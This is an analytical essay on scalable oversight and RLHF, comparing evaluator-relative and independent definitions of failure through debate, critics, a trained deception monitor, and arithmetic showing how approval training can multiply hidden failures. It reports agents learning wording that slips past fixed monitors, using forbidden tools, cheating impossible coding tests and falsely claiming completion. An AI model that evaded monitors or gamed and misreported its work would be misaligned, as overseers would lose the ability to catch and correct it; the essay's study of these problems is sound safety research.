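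Plagiarism creates the same problem in more ordinary work, because it is easy to commit and hard to find. In an invented case, A writes short stories, and B is a better writer and critic than A. An original story by A is worth 6 to B, and a copied story is worth nothing. A can write an original and receive 6, or copy a fine story from an out-of-print collection, for which B will pay 8 unless it discovers the source. Copying takes A a single lookup, while B may have to search every book that A could have read. If B finds the source 10% of the time and then pays nothing, copying earns on average

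$$0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 0 = 7.2$$

which is more than 6, so A does better by copying. A can predict that B will overpay for copied stories and pay the right price for original ones, which violates the condition. B's greater skill doesn't help, because what B lacks is the title of one book.

B can make copying not worthwhile by finding the source more than 25% of the time, or by keeping its 10% detection rate and imposing a penalty of more than 12 for each copy it finds. If B never finds the source, no penalty is large enough. In another of jessicat's examples, some pictures of cats contain hidden messages, and B has to give every picture the same reward because it can't tell which ones contain them.

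One remedy is to let B see how A produced the output, since a log showing that A opened the collection would expose the copying. But jessicat points out that B would have to understand something about how A thinks, and if A reproduces the story from memory, the log may not show a lookup. The idealised definition still classifies the copied story correctly, because an evaluator who knew about the collection would reject it, but it is hard to make B's rewards match that verdict.

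### Critics, decomposition and debate

In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, on Arbital, Christiano sketches a way to bring an actual evaluator closer to the idealised one. One AI model proposes actions, and the system carries out 99% of them directly. For the remaining 1%, a second model decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it does, a person consults as many AI assistants as necessary and then scores both the proposal and the challenge +1 or −1.

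Christiano says the scheme rests on three hopes. The first is that AI systems will be nearly as good at explaining their choices as at making them. The second is that a person with assistants will be able to judge those explanations as well as someone as clever as the assistants could. The third is that no model will learn to make bad proposals that survive criticism. An earlier version passed the models' messages through a slightly less intelligent filter before the person saw them. Christiano dropped the filter after realising that the cleverer models might communicate with it implicitly.

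One kind of assistant is a *critic*, an AI model that points out possible faults for the evaluator to check. Instead of searching a long program for a bug, the evaluator only has to look at the line the critic names and decide whether the complaint is right. Reviewers with AI critics have caught more bugs in AI-written code than reviewers without them. The method depends on faults being much easier to check than to find, and on the critic raising the faults that matter. If a critic names the book and page a story came from, B can compare the two in a minute, but a critic that has never encountered the book can't point B to it.

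*Decomposition* splits a judgement too big for one person into smaller ones. To judge whether a fifty-page report is accurate, the evaluator asks whether each claim has a source, whether the source supports the claim, and whether the conclusion follows from the claims. AI models can answer these smaller questions, splitting them further if necessary, and the evaluator combines the answers. This assumes that the failure will show up in one of the pieces, but it may not if every paragraph is true and the selection of facts is misleading. It also assumes that mistakes don't accumulate. If a verdict depends on 50 independent checks, each 99% reliable, the chance that all of them are right is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%.

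In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person decides which is more convincing. The debaters can narrow the dispute to a point that the judge can easily check. Suppose a conclusion depends on a million facts and one debater says that one of them is false. The judge asks which half contains the false one, then which half of that half, and reaches a single fact after 20 steps. *The Oversight Game* (2025) summarises the theoretical result that, if both debaters play optimally, a judge limited to quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE. This is a large class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, but perhaps only over an astronomically long time. Later proofs reduce the computing power the method requires and set out conditions under which a similar procedure remains reliable.

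Debate depends on lies being easier to expose than to protect. That fails if a dishonest debater can build a long argument with a false step that neither side can locate, because the honest debater then can't say which half of the argument contains it. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), debate has helped judges in experiments when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, but it brought little benefit when both had the same information, and extra rounds of argument added nothing. Debate may work mainly by passing on information. That would help with the copied story, where the information B lacks is a title, but much less with the chess sacrifice, where Hugh can see the whole board and doesn't understand it. *Human-AI Complementarity* also lists two forms of decomposition, iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling, among the methods that nobody had yet evaluated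 on realistic tasks.

### Training a monitor to expose deception

Most of these methods give the evaluator help that stays the same while the agent changes. In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained the helper alongside the agent. They started from the observation that evaluators of AI agents mostly see the final result and few of the steps behind it, which can lead them to reward deception. Theorems on partial observation also imply this.

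In their set-up, the agent does a task and earns the observed reward. A second model, the monitor, reads the full record of what the agent did, and either accuses it of a particular deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the verifier, stays fixed during training and rules on the monitor's claim. An ideal verifier would give the monitor the score

$$V = \begin{cases} +c & \text{if it correctly exposes deception} \\ 0 & \text{if it correctly reports that there is none} \\ -c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

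False accusations and missed deceptions both receive the lowest score. The agent earns its observed reward minus λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty, like the fine for copied stories. In the training runs, Li and colleagues set negative scores to zero when calculating the penalty, so the agent gained nothing when the monitor was mistaken.

They prove that with a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, every equilibrium of this game is faithful, meaning that the monitor exposes any deception and the agent doesn't deceive. An equilibrium is a pair of strategies in which neither player could do better by changing only its own. The result still holds with an imperfect verifier if the penalty is large enough and the verifier's error ε is below *c*/2, where ε is the largest gap between the verifier's average score for a claim and the score a perfect verifier would give it.

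The limit of *c*/2 comes from the smallest difference between a right claim and a wrong one. Suppose *c* is 1 and the agent has done nothing deceptive. An honest report deserves 0 and an invented accusation deserves −1. If the verifier can be off by 0.4, the honest report might get −0.4 and the accusation −0.6, so the honest report still scores higher. If it can be off by 0.6, the honest report might get −0.6 and the accusation −0.4, and the monitor learns to invent accusations. As with the fine for plagiarism, the scores don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the options correctly.

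To keep the verifier's error low, Li and colleagues made the monitor name the suspicious behaviour, quote evidence from the record and explain how the two were connected. A program checked that the quotations were real, and the verifier then judged whether they supported the accusation. With this design, the measured error was 0.485*c*, 0.399*c* or 0.176*c*, depending on which model was the verifier. Without the quotation check, the error rose to 1.013*c*, and the agent used a forbidden tool in 99.9% of cases.

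All three versions of the full design were below the limit, but the worst was close to it. The measured figures are twice the rate of the verifier's more common error, because wrongly rejecting a valid accusation turns +*c* into −*c*. The condition therefore amounts to an error rate below 25%, and the worst of the three verifiers rejected 24.3% of valid accusations. The theorem's condition also applies to the worst error on any possible record, whereas these figures appear to be averages over the records tested, so they don't establish that the condition held.

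Li and colleagues tested the method on three small language models, Gemma-3-4B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, in three settings. They started with agents that had already become deceptive through reward training. In the role-playing test, the agent played a professional with a hidden motive or a concealed mistake, and a user asked about it. In SearchQA, the agent answered factual questions and had access to the correct answers, which it was forbidden to use. In WebShop, it bought products online and had two forbidden tools that made the job easier. "Honest success" in the table means completing the task without the forbidden tools.

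| | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play deception, reward training only | 93.4% | 76.7% | 30.9% |
| Role-play deception, trained monitor | 6.3% | 9.4% | 7.2% |
| SearchQA honest success, best alternative | 21.3% | 27.6% | 37.6% |
| SearchQA honest success, trained monitor | 38.2% | 46.8% | 47.4% |
| WebShop honest success, best alternative | 17.2% | 15.6% | 80.5% |
| WebShop honest success, trained monitor | 67.2% | 79.7% | 85.9% |

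The improvement is large for the smaller models. For Qwen3-8B in WebShop it is only about five percentage points, because fixed monitors already did well there. In role-play, Qwen3-8B was deceptive in 96.6% of cases with one fixed monitor, compared with 30.9% after reward training alone. Li and colleagues observed that agents under fixed monitoring often became more honest at first, then found wording that got past the monitor, which training reinforced. Some agents admitted a mistake but presented a malicious motive as an accident. A somewhat better-informed evaluator can apparently increase deception if the agent has time to learn what that evaluator misses.

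The monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent. When Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller and older model, monitored Qwen3-8B, role-play deception was 5.6% and honest success in WebShop was 85.2%. This fits the informed oversight problem well, since the monitor's advantage came from reading the full record. However, the verifier in that test was as large as the agent.

The role-play results depend on another evaluator. GPT-5.6 Sol classified answers as deceptive or not, and its labels matched those of human reviewers on 93.3% of 480 samples. The 6.7% disagreement rate is about as high as the deception rate that remained after training, so the difference between 6% and 9% deserves little weight. The evidence from SearchQA and WebShop is firmer because a log records whether the agent used a forbidden tool. But the researchers had put those tools there and knew what to look for. If an agent copied a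 story from memory, the monitor would have nothing to quote as evidence.

### The verdict that nobody gives

This view defines error by Hugh's considered judgement, which is hypothetical and which even a trained monitor doesn't supply. A reward has to come from a judgement that someone or something has actually made. If the critic, the debaters and the monitor all overlook a failure, it earns the same reward as sound work. An opponent can therefore argue that the idealised definition changes nothing in training, because rewards still depend on which failures are noticed.

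Christiano acknowledges this difficulty in *Abstract approval-direction*. He notes that training on examples of reflection requires carrying out the reflection, so it has to be fairly short, perhaps a week of interaction between people and existing AI systems. He calls it a big open question whether that much reflection would leave a person well enough informed.

Everyday checking is far more superficial than a better-informed evaluator's would be. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people who use AI agents said they commonly judged only the visible result. One participant asked an agent to implement something, checked a few functions and carried on without reading the code. Participants checked more when they thought the stakes were high. AI companies may not be doing much better with their own systems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented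 case of a leading AI company using methods such as debate in production, though a company could be using them without saying so.

Defenders of the idealised definition can reply that it sets the target, and that the techniques narrow the gap between the target and the signal. A target can be useful even if nobody can observe it directly. Suppose the developers of the robot hand can afford either a second camera or a second person to watch the same video. If the standard is the evaluator's actual verdict, neither would make the verdicts more correct. But if the standard is what a better-informed evaluator would say, the camera is the better choice, because the second person would miss the same thing as the first.

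There is some evidence that help narrows the gap. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) chose tasks that specialists could do but ordinary people and the AI models of the time could not. Ordinary people who chatted with an unreliable AI assistant while working on these tasks did substantially better than the assistant alone, and better than they had done without it. The researchers could measure this improvement because specialists knew which answers were right. On a task that no specialist can do, researchers could not check in this way whether the assistant had improved people's judgement or only their confidence.

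The gap may also be hardest to narrow where it matters most. In *In defense of maximization*, Christiano considers the worry that the highest-rated action might be one that the evaluator is bound to misunderstand. He expected AI assistants to catch most such actions, and said he had no credible concrete scenario in which maximising approval was especially problematic. Li and colleagues' agents found wording that got past a fixed monitor, which is arguably a small example of such a scenario. Adapting the monitor helped a great deal, but only with deceptions it could find in the record.

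The reply works best where more time or help would reveal the failure, as with the copied story or the wrong name in the letter. It is less convincing for jessicat's cat pictures. Suppose an agent hides a message in a picture, and only the recipient's key can reveal it. An evaluator could study the picture for a year, with every available assistant, and still not be able to tell it from a harmless one. The idealised definition can count the picture as an error only if "more information" includes the key. But the only reason to give the evaluator the key, rather than some other missing fact, is that it reveals a failure that is already there.

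## The view that failures count whether or not anyone notices

Under the independent definition, a failure exists whether or not anyone notices it, just as the message hidden in the cat picture is there even if nobody has the key. Supporters of this view seldom argue about the word "error". Most are researchers who worry about what happens when developers treat approval as success, so they need a way to talk about failures that nobody has found. They make one claim about what counts as a failure and several about what training does, and many of the objections apply only to the claims about training.

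### Software that fails silently

The simplest version of the case comes from John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), a post on a forum for AI alignment research. Wentworth imagines a software executive who, worried about bugs, pays developers for changes that reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard and docks their pay for changes that increase it. The developers respond by removing the messages. Suppose a payroll program used to report an error when it couldn't read an employee's hours, and now it enters zero instead. The program still can't read the timesheet, but the dashboard shows one fewer error and nobody looks for the cause. Wentworth expects the product to get worse over time as more problems go undetected.

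He thinks RLHF likewise fixes some problems and makes the rest harder to see. He gives the robot hand as an example.

The developers in this story know what they are doing, but Wentworth says the argument doesn't depend on the model being cunning. People systematically overlook some problems, and training will favour behaviour that exploits those blind spots even if the model has very little ability. The robot hand had no plan to deceive anyone, and the software story doesn't require one either. Suppose the developers have no idea how the company calculates their bonuses. Some happen to write code that reports faults and others write code that doesn't. The second group earns more, wins promotion and trains the new recruits. After a few years most of the company's software fails silently, although nobody decided to hide anything.

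The argument has five steps:

1. For many tasks, whether an output does what was wanted doesn't depend on anyone noticing.
2. Evaluators miss some failures, and they tend to miss the same kinds repeatedly.
3. Training rewards approval, so an unnoticed failure earns as much as a success and more than a noticed failure.
4. Training therefore makes noticed failures rarer, while unnoticed failures survive and may become more common.
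5. Developers learn what to fix by seeing what goes wrong, so they lose the information they need to fix the failures that remain.

The fourth step contains two claims of very different strength. The first is that a clean record can be misleading. The invented evaluator caught 18 of 30 failures. If training removed those 18 and changed nothing else, the system would be better than before, but it would still have 12 failures that the evaluator does not notice. The second claim is that training would also increase the number of unnoticed failures, perhaps from 12 to 20 or 40. This depends on how easily training can find behaviour that fools the evaluator.

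Wentworth overstates the fifth step when he writes that RLHF "breaks" the loop of seeing problems and fixing them. A commenter on his post objected that RLHF partly fixes problems and partly hides them, and that the fixing could be what makes a project succeed. Wentworth replied that companies will fix visible problems anyway, because customers complain and engineers file bug reports, so research on RLHF adds little. But if customers complain, problems can also come to light outside the training ratings. The loop is damaged to the extent that customers and engineers overlook the same things as the evaluators. This must vary a great deal between products, since people will notice a missing salary payment much sooner than a slightly wrong tax calculation.

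### Whether developers can still find the problems

In his 2023 defence of RLHF, Christiano also answers the charge that it hides problems. He accepts that some outputs look fine but are bad. He replies that developers can still train models without RLHF, or train a model under a weak overseer and have a stronger one check the results. For example, they could train a model on the ratings of people who have two minutes to read each program, then give the programs to experts who have a whole day. Christiano thinks RLHF makes such research easier because it produces realistic cases of models misleading their overseers.

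This is a good answer to the fifth step wherever a stronger overseer exists and somebody pays for the check. It doesn't answer the earlier steps and relies on them, since the stronger overseer is there to find failures that the weaker one approved. Training a second model without RLHF is less helpful, because it can show which failures were common before RLHF, but the worry is about failures that RLHF has made more common in the first model.

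Christiano also doubts that hiding superficial problems does much harm. The claim that it does assumes that developers who kept seeing the problems would look for the root causes. He calls this unreasonably optimistic, and expects that they would find some other quick fix or turn to RLHF later. He is probably right about developers, and this weakens Wentworth's claim that RLHF is "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. But if developers apply another quick fix and ask the same evaluators whether it worked, they will still keep whatever failures the evaluators don't notice. Wentworth describes this too, as an organisation that trains on the problems it sees until it no longer sees any.

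He also considers the objection that his argument proves too much, since organisations reward people for hiding problems all the time and humanity is still here. He answers that organisations do hide problems, often until after a disaster, and that humanity has survived because wiping it out with twentieth-century capabilities is hard. This works as a defence of the modest claim, since a railway can survive for decades while concealing faults in its signals.

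Societies have survived dysfunctional organisations, which is some evidence against the claim that hidden problems in AI systems will end in catastrophe. Societies can limit the damage these organisations do because companies lose customers, governments lose elections, and courts intervene. These safeguards may fail against AI systems far more capable than any organisation, as Wentworth fears, but the history of organisations can't settle whether they will.

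### Learning the evaluators' mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thinks advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, argues that collecting more ratings and training a better reward model wouldn't correct for bad ratings. In a 2022 list of dangers on the website of MIRI, a research institute he co-founded, he writes that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors". A model that accurately learns their ratings therefore learns these errors too, and ends up with an inaccurate description of what people want.

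Suppose evaluators compare 1,000 pairs of clips of the robot hand. In 900 pairs, the clip that looks more like a grasp really is better, and they choose it. In the other 100, a fake grasp looks better than a clumsy real one, and they choose the fake 90 times. The rule "real grasps are better" predicts 910 of the 1,000 choices, while the rule "whatever looks like a grasp from this camera is better" predicts 990. A more powerful reward model trained on more data is therefore more likely to learn the wrong rule.

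The wrong rule is right in nine cases out of ten, so it is fair to ask how much this matters. The alignment researcher Eli Tyre put a similar question to Wentworth in a published dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* (2023). Wentworth answered that a reward model could safely be slightly wrong everywhere, but that ratings are very wrong in particular places. On a visit to a theme park, for example, he spends 95% of his time in queues, but they make up only about 30% of what he remembers. If he rates the day from memory, a system trained on his ratings gets too little reward for shortening the queues.

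The theme park example is also a problem for the idea that matters of taste are for the person judging to settle. No one is better placed than the visitor to say whether the visit was enjoyable, yet the visitor can be wrong. Someone defending the visitor's verdict might say that people really care about the memory, but many visitors would still welcome shorter queues.

Yudkowsky then makes the much stronger claim that a system that perfectly maximised human ratings would kill the raters. A system can get high ratings by deceiving, corrupting or replacing the raters, so a high rating isn't reliable proof that it did what they wanted.

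Alex Turner, another alignment researcher, objects that this way of thinking treats reward as something the model will pursue. In his view, reward is a tool for shaping how a model thinks, and the finished model may not pursue reward at all. A trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs might first give it a treat for lifting its front paws. The treat rewards something short of the trainer's goal, but it can still help produce the right behaviour. Similarly, imperfect ratings might produce a model with good aims.

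Turner makes a strong objection to the prediction that models trained on ratings will try to seize control of the ratings. But Wentworth points out in the dialogue with Tyre that Yudkowsky's statement about raters is conditional. It describes what would happen if a system maximised ratings, and leaves open whether training produces such a system.

The objection hardly affects the argument about silent failures, which does not depend on the robot hand having valued approval. Training reinforced whatever had produced the approved clips, as Turner's account of reward predicts. His account does give reason to doubt how far the damage spreads, because a model rewarded mostly for real successes may acquire habits that carry over to cases where the ratings are wrong. Tyre similarly argued that RLHF reinforces a mixture of doing what looks good and doing what is good. Wentworth replied that wherever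 the two differ in training, what looks good earns more reward. Both points seem correct, so the outcome depends on how often what looks good differs from what is good, and how much training exploits the difference.

Other researchers have mostly accepted Yudkowsky's premise and argued about its importance. *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022) records the views of eight team members on each item in his list. They noted that people often agreed with an argument as stated but disagreed about how much risk it implied. One mostly agreed with the item about raters' errors but found it misleading, because a major hope is to build an oversight process that is smarter than the model and whose systematic errors the model couldn't easily exploit.

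This is the hope behind the idealised evaluator, and Wentworth accepts part of it. When Tyre asked whether the problem would disappear if the raters were omniscient, Wentworth answered that, roughly speaking, it would. Some uncertainty would remain, because if high ratings and happy people always went together in training, the training data would not determine which of the two the system was aiming for.

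### Reported crime and actual crime

Christiano defends RLHF, but his *What failure looks like* (2019) is one of the best-known statements of the worry about unnoticed failures. It contrasts goals that are easy to measure with the harder goals behind them. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true, and reducing reported crimes is easier to measure than preventing crime. Institutions already favour what they can measure. Christiano expects machine learning to widen the gap between the two kinds of goal, because it can try a huge number of strategies and keep the ones that improve the measurement.

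In his scenario, law enforcement drives down complaints and makes people feel safer, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. For a while, people correct the measures when they see that something is wrong, but the system becomes too complex for them to keep up. People may never all agree that things have gone wrong, because the system has learned to improve the evidence they would use to judge.

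Crime statistics show a gap between reported and actual crime. According to the Presley Center (2026), a criminology centre at the University of California, Riverside, official US police figures for rape and sexual assault fell from 0.45 to 0.40 incidents per 1,000 people between 2022 and 2023. Over the same period, the estimate from a national survey that asks people about their experiences as victims rose from 0.40 to 0.78. Someone with only the police figures would have seen a modest improvement.

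In 2022 the police figure was higher than the survey's estimate of all incidents, reported or not, which could not happen if both sources counted the same things without error. The survey has its own faults, so it can't be treated as the true count when checking the police figures, but it is useful because people can tell an interviewer about a crime they never reported. The gap does not show that the police hid anything, since victims may just have come forward less often.

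Failures often go unrecorded unless a victim complains. The economist Canice Prendergast studied how police officers responded to oversight and found signs of what he calls "drive and wave" policing, in which officers disengage from their work. The Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study explains that burglary and assault victims typically call the station, and the record this creates makes officers more inclined to respond. Police often detect drug offences only when an officer witnesses them, and narcotics arrests fell. The drop in arrests is weak evidence of how many drugs people were selling. Similarly, a user may complain about a program that crashes, but an invented quotation in a long report may enter the record only if an evaluator looks it up.

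Deliberate concealment is harder to study, because people who alter records try not to leave a trace. In a paper on how performance targets affect the police, Eckhouse notes that theory predicts manipulation of crime statistics, but researchers see only the altered data. Police departments can reclassify a reported rape as "unfounded", meaning they concluded it didn't occur, but they can't do this with other violent crimes. Eckhouse uses that difference to look for signs of manipulation. Eckhouse's model also suggests that monitoring can lead even public-spirited officials to focus on work that isn't in the public interest, so a record can become a worse measure of what it is supposed to track even if nobody involved is corrupt.

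Christiano's comparison with law enforcement is weaker as evidence about AI training. Police forces employ people who understand their targets and have careers to protect, while a model in training may have no comparable understanding or motive. The crime figures support the first step of the argument, that something can go wrong without being recorded, but they don't show what training will do.

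### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute apply the argument to work that experts review. They consider a plan to have AI agents do more and more of the research needed to make the next generation of AI safe. The research would end in an estimate of the probability that the next model is not *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. They assume that the agents doing the research aren't scheming, and argue that the estimate could still be badly wrong.

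Some of this research, such as a mathematical proof, is easy to check. It is harder to judge how well a test of honesty predicts a model's behaviour in situations too dangerous to try out. Human judgement is systematically flawed on hard-to-check tasks like this. If developers train agents on such judgements, the agents become better at producing research that looks correct to reviewers. Training removes the kinds of mistake that reviewers catch but leaves others, which reviewers with the same blind spots will also miss when they inspect the finished research.

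Human researchers also want to impress reviewers, and Bowkis and colleagues admit that human research contains systematic errors. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance supposed to carry light. But Bowkis and colleagues argue that training optimises an agent's work for approval more strongly than a career optimises a person's, so a paper that has passed review may deserve less trust if an agent wrote it. This seems right if the agent and the person started with similar numbers of mistakes. If the agent is much more careful than the person, its paper could still deserve more trust.

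They also expect agents to make alien mistakes, meaning mistakes unlike those people make. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the purpose of a test to the model taking it. A human researcher probably wouldn't do that, and a reviewer might not think to check for it. By itself, this is a weaker reason for concern than selection, because strangeness can also make a mistake easier to spot. The combination is worse, because if agents make many strange mistakes and training removes the conspicuous ones, reviewers will be left with strange mistakes that are hard to notice.

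Correlation creates a different difficulty, because it can mislead people even when every paper is honest about its own uncertainty. Imagine ten papers, each with a 20% chance of being wrong, that all conclude the next model is safe. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is

$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001$$

or about one in ten million. If all ten rest on one shared assumption, and the 20% is the chance that the assumption is false, then the chance that all ten are wrong is 20%. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI research to have more of these hidden connections than human research, because copies of the same model share their weights (the numbers that training adjusts), their training data and the reward models that shaped them. Agents can also write papers faster than people can read them, and may eventually rely on arguments that no person can follow.

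As evidence that current models already make such errors, Bowkis and colleagues cite AI companies' tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and in 29% of samples OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported that it had finished. However, testers could count these failures because they knew the tasks were impossible, so the figures don't show whether errors are concentrated where reviewers miss them. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch.

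Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research*, is more hopeful about part of this work. He thinks a lot of alignment research resembles normal science, which humanity has a good record of evaluating. Bowkis and colleagues agree that science has generally corrected its mistakes, but they doubt that alignment research can depend on this, because developers might release a dangerous model before anyone discovers the mistake. Much of the disagreement is about how much of the research is hard to check. Bowkis and colleagues' argument is weak for an experiment that another team can repeat next week, but stronger for the judgement about what the experiment implies for a model that doesn't exist yet.

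### Unnoticed failures that training did not cause

Some unnoticed failures don't come from training. Wentworth imagines asking a future AI model for a cheap fusion generator that a person could build in a garage. The design works and its owner shares the plans online, but the generator is also easy to turn into a bomb. The model would have said so if anyone had asked, but nobody did. In this story, the failure went unnoticed because people didn't know what to look for, not because training had taught the model to hide anything or an evaluator had rewarded it for silence.

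The person asked for a generator and got one, so the output is an error only if we count the purposes behind the request, which surely included not giving everyone a bomb. The independent definition is therefore less simple than it first appears, because "what was wanted" can include things that nobody said or thought about.

Another of Wentworth's examples shows why he doesn't let a better-informed evaluator decide what counts as a failure. A medieval lord watches an enemy make gunpowder from dung, coal and brimstone. One AI adviser warns that the powder will explode, and another says the enemy is performing a ceremony that lets people see distant places. The lord knows too little chemistry to tell which is right, even if the advisers debate each other. Someone could define the right answer as what the lord would say after learning enough chemistry, but the powder would explode even if he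 never learned any.

The independent definition works less well when people haven't settled what they want. In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth describes Alice, who asks for a "flurgle" without knowing whether she means a chair, a petunia, a volcano or a whale. Bob gives her a petunia, and perhaps no fact yet determines whether that is what she wants. Wentworth regards working out what we want as a central problem in alignment, so he can't assume that every output is already either a success or a failure. The definition works much better for payroll, robot grasps and quotations, where the purpose is clear enough for an output to fail without anyone knowing.

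Someone can accept that unnoticed failures count and still doubt that training multiplies them. Noticed and unnoticed failures often have the same cause. If a model writes buggy programs because it is bad at programming, training that improves its programming may remove bugs that evaluators would never have found. In other tasks, the easiest way to win approval may be to make failures harder to find. Which effect is larger is an empirical question and could differ from one task to the next.

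Researchers cannot investigate that question using the evaluator-relative definition, because under that definition the miss rate is always zero. Even a researcher who hopes to show that RLHF reduces unnoticed failures must first count them as failures.

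## When training favours failures that go unnoticed

Training on approval might reduce or increase the number of failures that evaluators don't notice. Simple arithmetic can give either result, depending mainly on how often the model succeeds before training and how good its failures look compared with its successes.

### Keeping only the approved outputs

The simplest way to train on approval is to collect a model's outputs, throw away the ones the evaluator flags, and train the model to imitate the rest. In a hypothetical example, 80% of a model's programs are correct, and the evaluator flags none of these. Another 15% fail visibly, for example by crashing, and the evaluator flags 90% of these. The last 5% have hidden failures, such as slightly wrong answers on rare inputs, and the evaluator flags only 10% of these.

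Out of 1,000 programs, the evaluator approves all 800 correct ones, 15 of the 150 visible failures and 45 of the 50 hidden ones, which makes 860. Suppose the new model produces each kind in the same proportions as the approved set, and the same evaluator checks its work:

| | Before | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 93.0% |
| Visible failures | 15% | 1.7% |
| Hidden failures | 5% | 5.2% |
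| All failures | 20% | 7.0% |
| Failures the evaluator notices | 14% | 2.1% |
| Miss rate | 30% | 70% |

The model now fails about a third as often as before. The evaluator's record shows an 85% fall, which overstates the improvement because it includes only the failures the evaluator noticed. The miss rate, meaning the share of failures that go unnoticed, has risen from a quarter to three quarters, but a user is only slightly more likely than before to receive a hidden failure. A rising miss rate, like the one Wen and colleagues found, is therefore compatible with a model that fails less often.

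The share of each kind of output changes according to a simple rule:

$$\text{new share} = \text{old share} \times \frac{\text{approval rate for that kind}}{\text{average approval rate}}$$

The share of hidden failures grew slightly because the evaluator approved 90% of them but only 86% of all outputs. This filter can't multiply the share of any kind of output by more than 1/0.86, or about 1.16, because no approval rate exceeds 100%. If the developer filters again, the evaluator approves about 98% of outputs, and the share of hidden failures starts to shrink, falling to 4.8% after the second round and 2.1% after the tenth. The evaluator approves correct programs a little more often than hidden failures, so correct programs slowly replace them.

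### Pushing harder for approval

RLHF usually pushes harder than one round of filtering. The training algorithm looks for the model that earns the highest average reward, minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. Write *p₀(y)* for the original probability of output *y*, *p(y)* for its new probability and *r(y)* for its reward. Training then tries to maximise

$$\sum_y p(y)\,r(y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y p(y)\ln\frac{p(y)}{p_0(y)}$$

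The second sum measures the drift, and β sets how much it costs. A small β means strong optimisation.

At the best choice of *p*, shifting a little probability from one output to another can't raise the total. This requires *r(y)* − β ln(*p(y)*/*p₀(y)*) to be equal for every output. Solving for *p(y)* gives

$$p(y) = \frac{p_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The new probability of an output is proportional to its old probability times *e* to the power *r*/β. An alignment researcher, Buck (2022), in *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is "good"*, used this result in the discussion below the post to compare RLHF with filtering.

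Now take a hard task on which the model is right only 1% of the time. Visible failures make up 79% of its outputs and hidden failures 20%. Let the reward be the approval rate, with the same evaluator as before, and set β to 0.1:

| | Before | Reward | Multiplier | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 1.0 | e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026 | 12.0% |
| Visible failures | 79% | 0.1 | e¹ ≈ 2.7 | 0.1% |
| Hidden failures | 20% | 0.9 | e⁹ ≈ 8,103 | 87.9% |

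The evaluator approved 27% of outputs before training and approves 91% afterwards. The model is twelve times as likely to be right as before, but it is still wrong 88% of the time. Unnoticed failures have risen from 26% of all outputs to 79%. In this example, training makes unnoticed failures more common, as Wentworth claims in the stronger version of the argument.

With the same β, the easier task turns out well. Correct programs rise from 80% to 97.8%, and hidden failures fall from 5% to 2.2%. The difference lies in where the model started, as the ratio of hidden failures to correct outputs makes clear:

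$$\frac{\text{hidden after}}{\text{correct after}} = \frac{\text{hidden before}}{\text{correct before}} \times e^{(r_{\text{hidden}} - r_{\text{correct}})/\beta}$$

In both tasks the last factor is *e*⁻¹, or about 0.37, so training reduces the ratio of hidden failures to correct outputs. On the hard task, however, that ratio only falls from 20 to about 7. Training eliminates nearly all the visible failures there, and most of their probability goes to hidden failures.

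Stronger optimisation would solve the problem in this example. If β falls to 0.02, correct outputs reach 88%, because strong enough optimisation greatly amplifies even a small advantage in approval. But that depends on the evaluator approving correct outputs more often than hidden failures. Suppose the evaluator approves only 80% of correct outputs on the easier task, perhaps because honest answers contain more caveats. With β at 0.1, hidden failures rise from 5% to about 15%. With β at 0.02, they rise to 90%, even though 80% of the model's outputs were correct before training. Its approval rate still rises, from 70% to 89%.

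Training therefore produces hidden failures when honest success is rare or looks worse than they do, and honest success when it is within reach and looks better. If the two look equally good, training leaves the ratio between them unchanged. Buck distinguishes cases where the overseer doesn't know whether an action is good from cases where the overseer is wrong about it. The formula shows that this distinction matters because an evaluator who can't tell gives the model no reason to prefer the correct output, while one who is wrong gives it a reason to prefer the failure.

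The formula describes the best result training could reach by reweighting outputs the model can already produce. Real networks can't adjust the probability of each output separately, so practice at writing correct programs may also remove hidden bugs on tasks the evaluator never saw, and practice at writing programs that look correct may spread them. The percentages are therefore less useful as predictions than the conditions that produce them.

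### Is filtering safer?

In the comments on Buck's post, davidad argued that filtering is safer than reinforcement learning because it doesn't change how the model produces answers. In text written by people, answers that look well reasoned tend to be coherent and consistent with other information, and much of that connection should survive filtering. Reinforcement learning can change the model so that its answers look well reasoned when they aren't.

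Sam Marks, working with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, built a small example of this. Their imaginary model has one part that makes outputs true and persuasive, a second that makes them only true, and a third that makes them only persuasive. The parts' weights add up to 1. If the third part produces the most persuasiveness, training for persuasiveness gives it all the weight, and average truthfulness drops to zero. But if the original model gave the first part any weight, choosing the model's most persuasive outputs would tend to favour truer ones.

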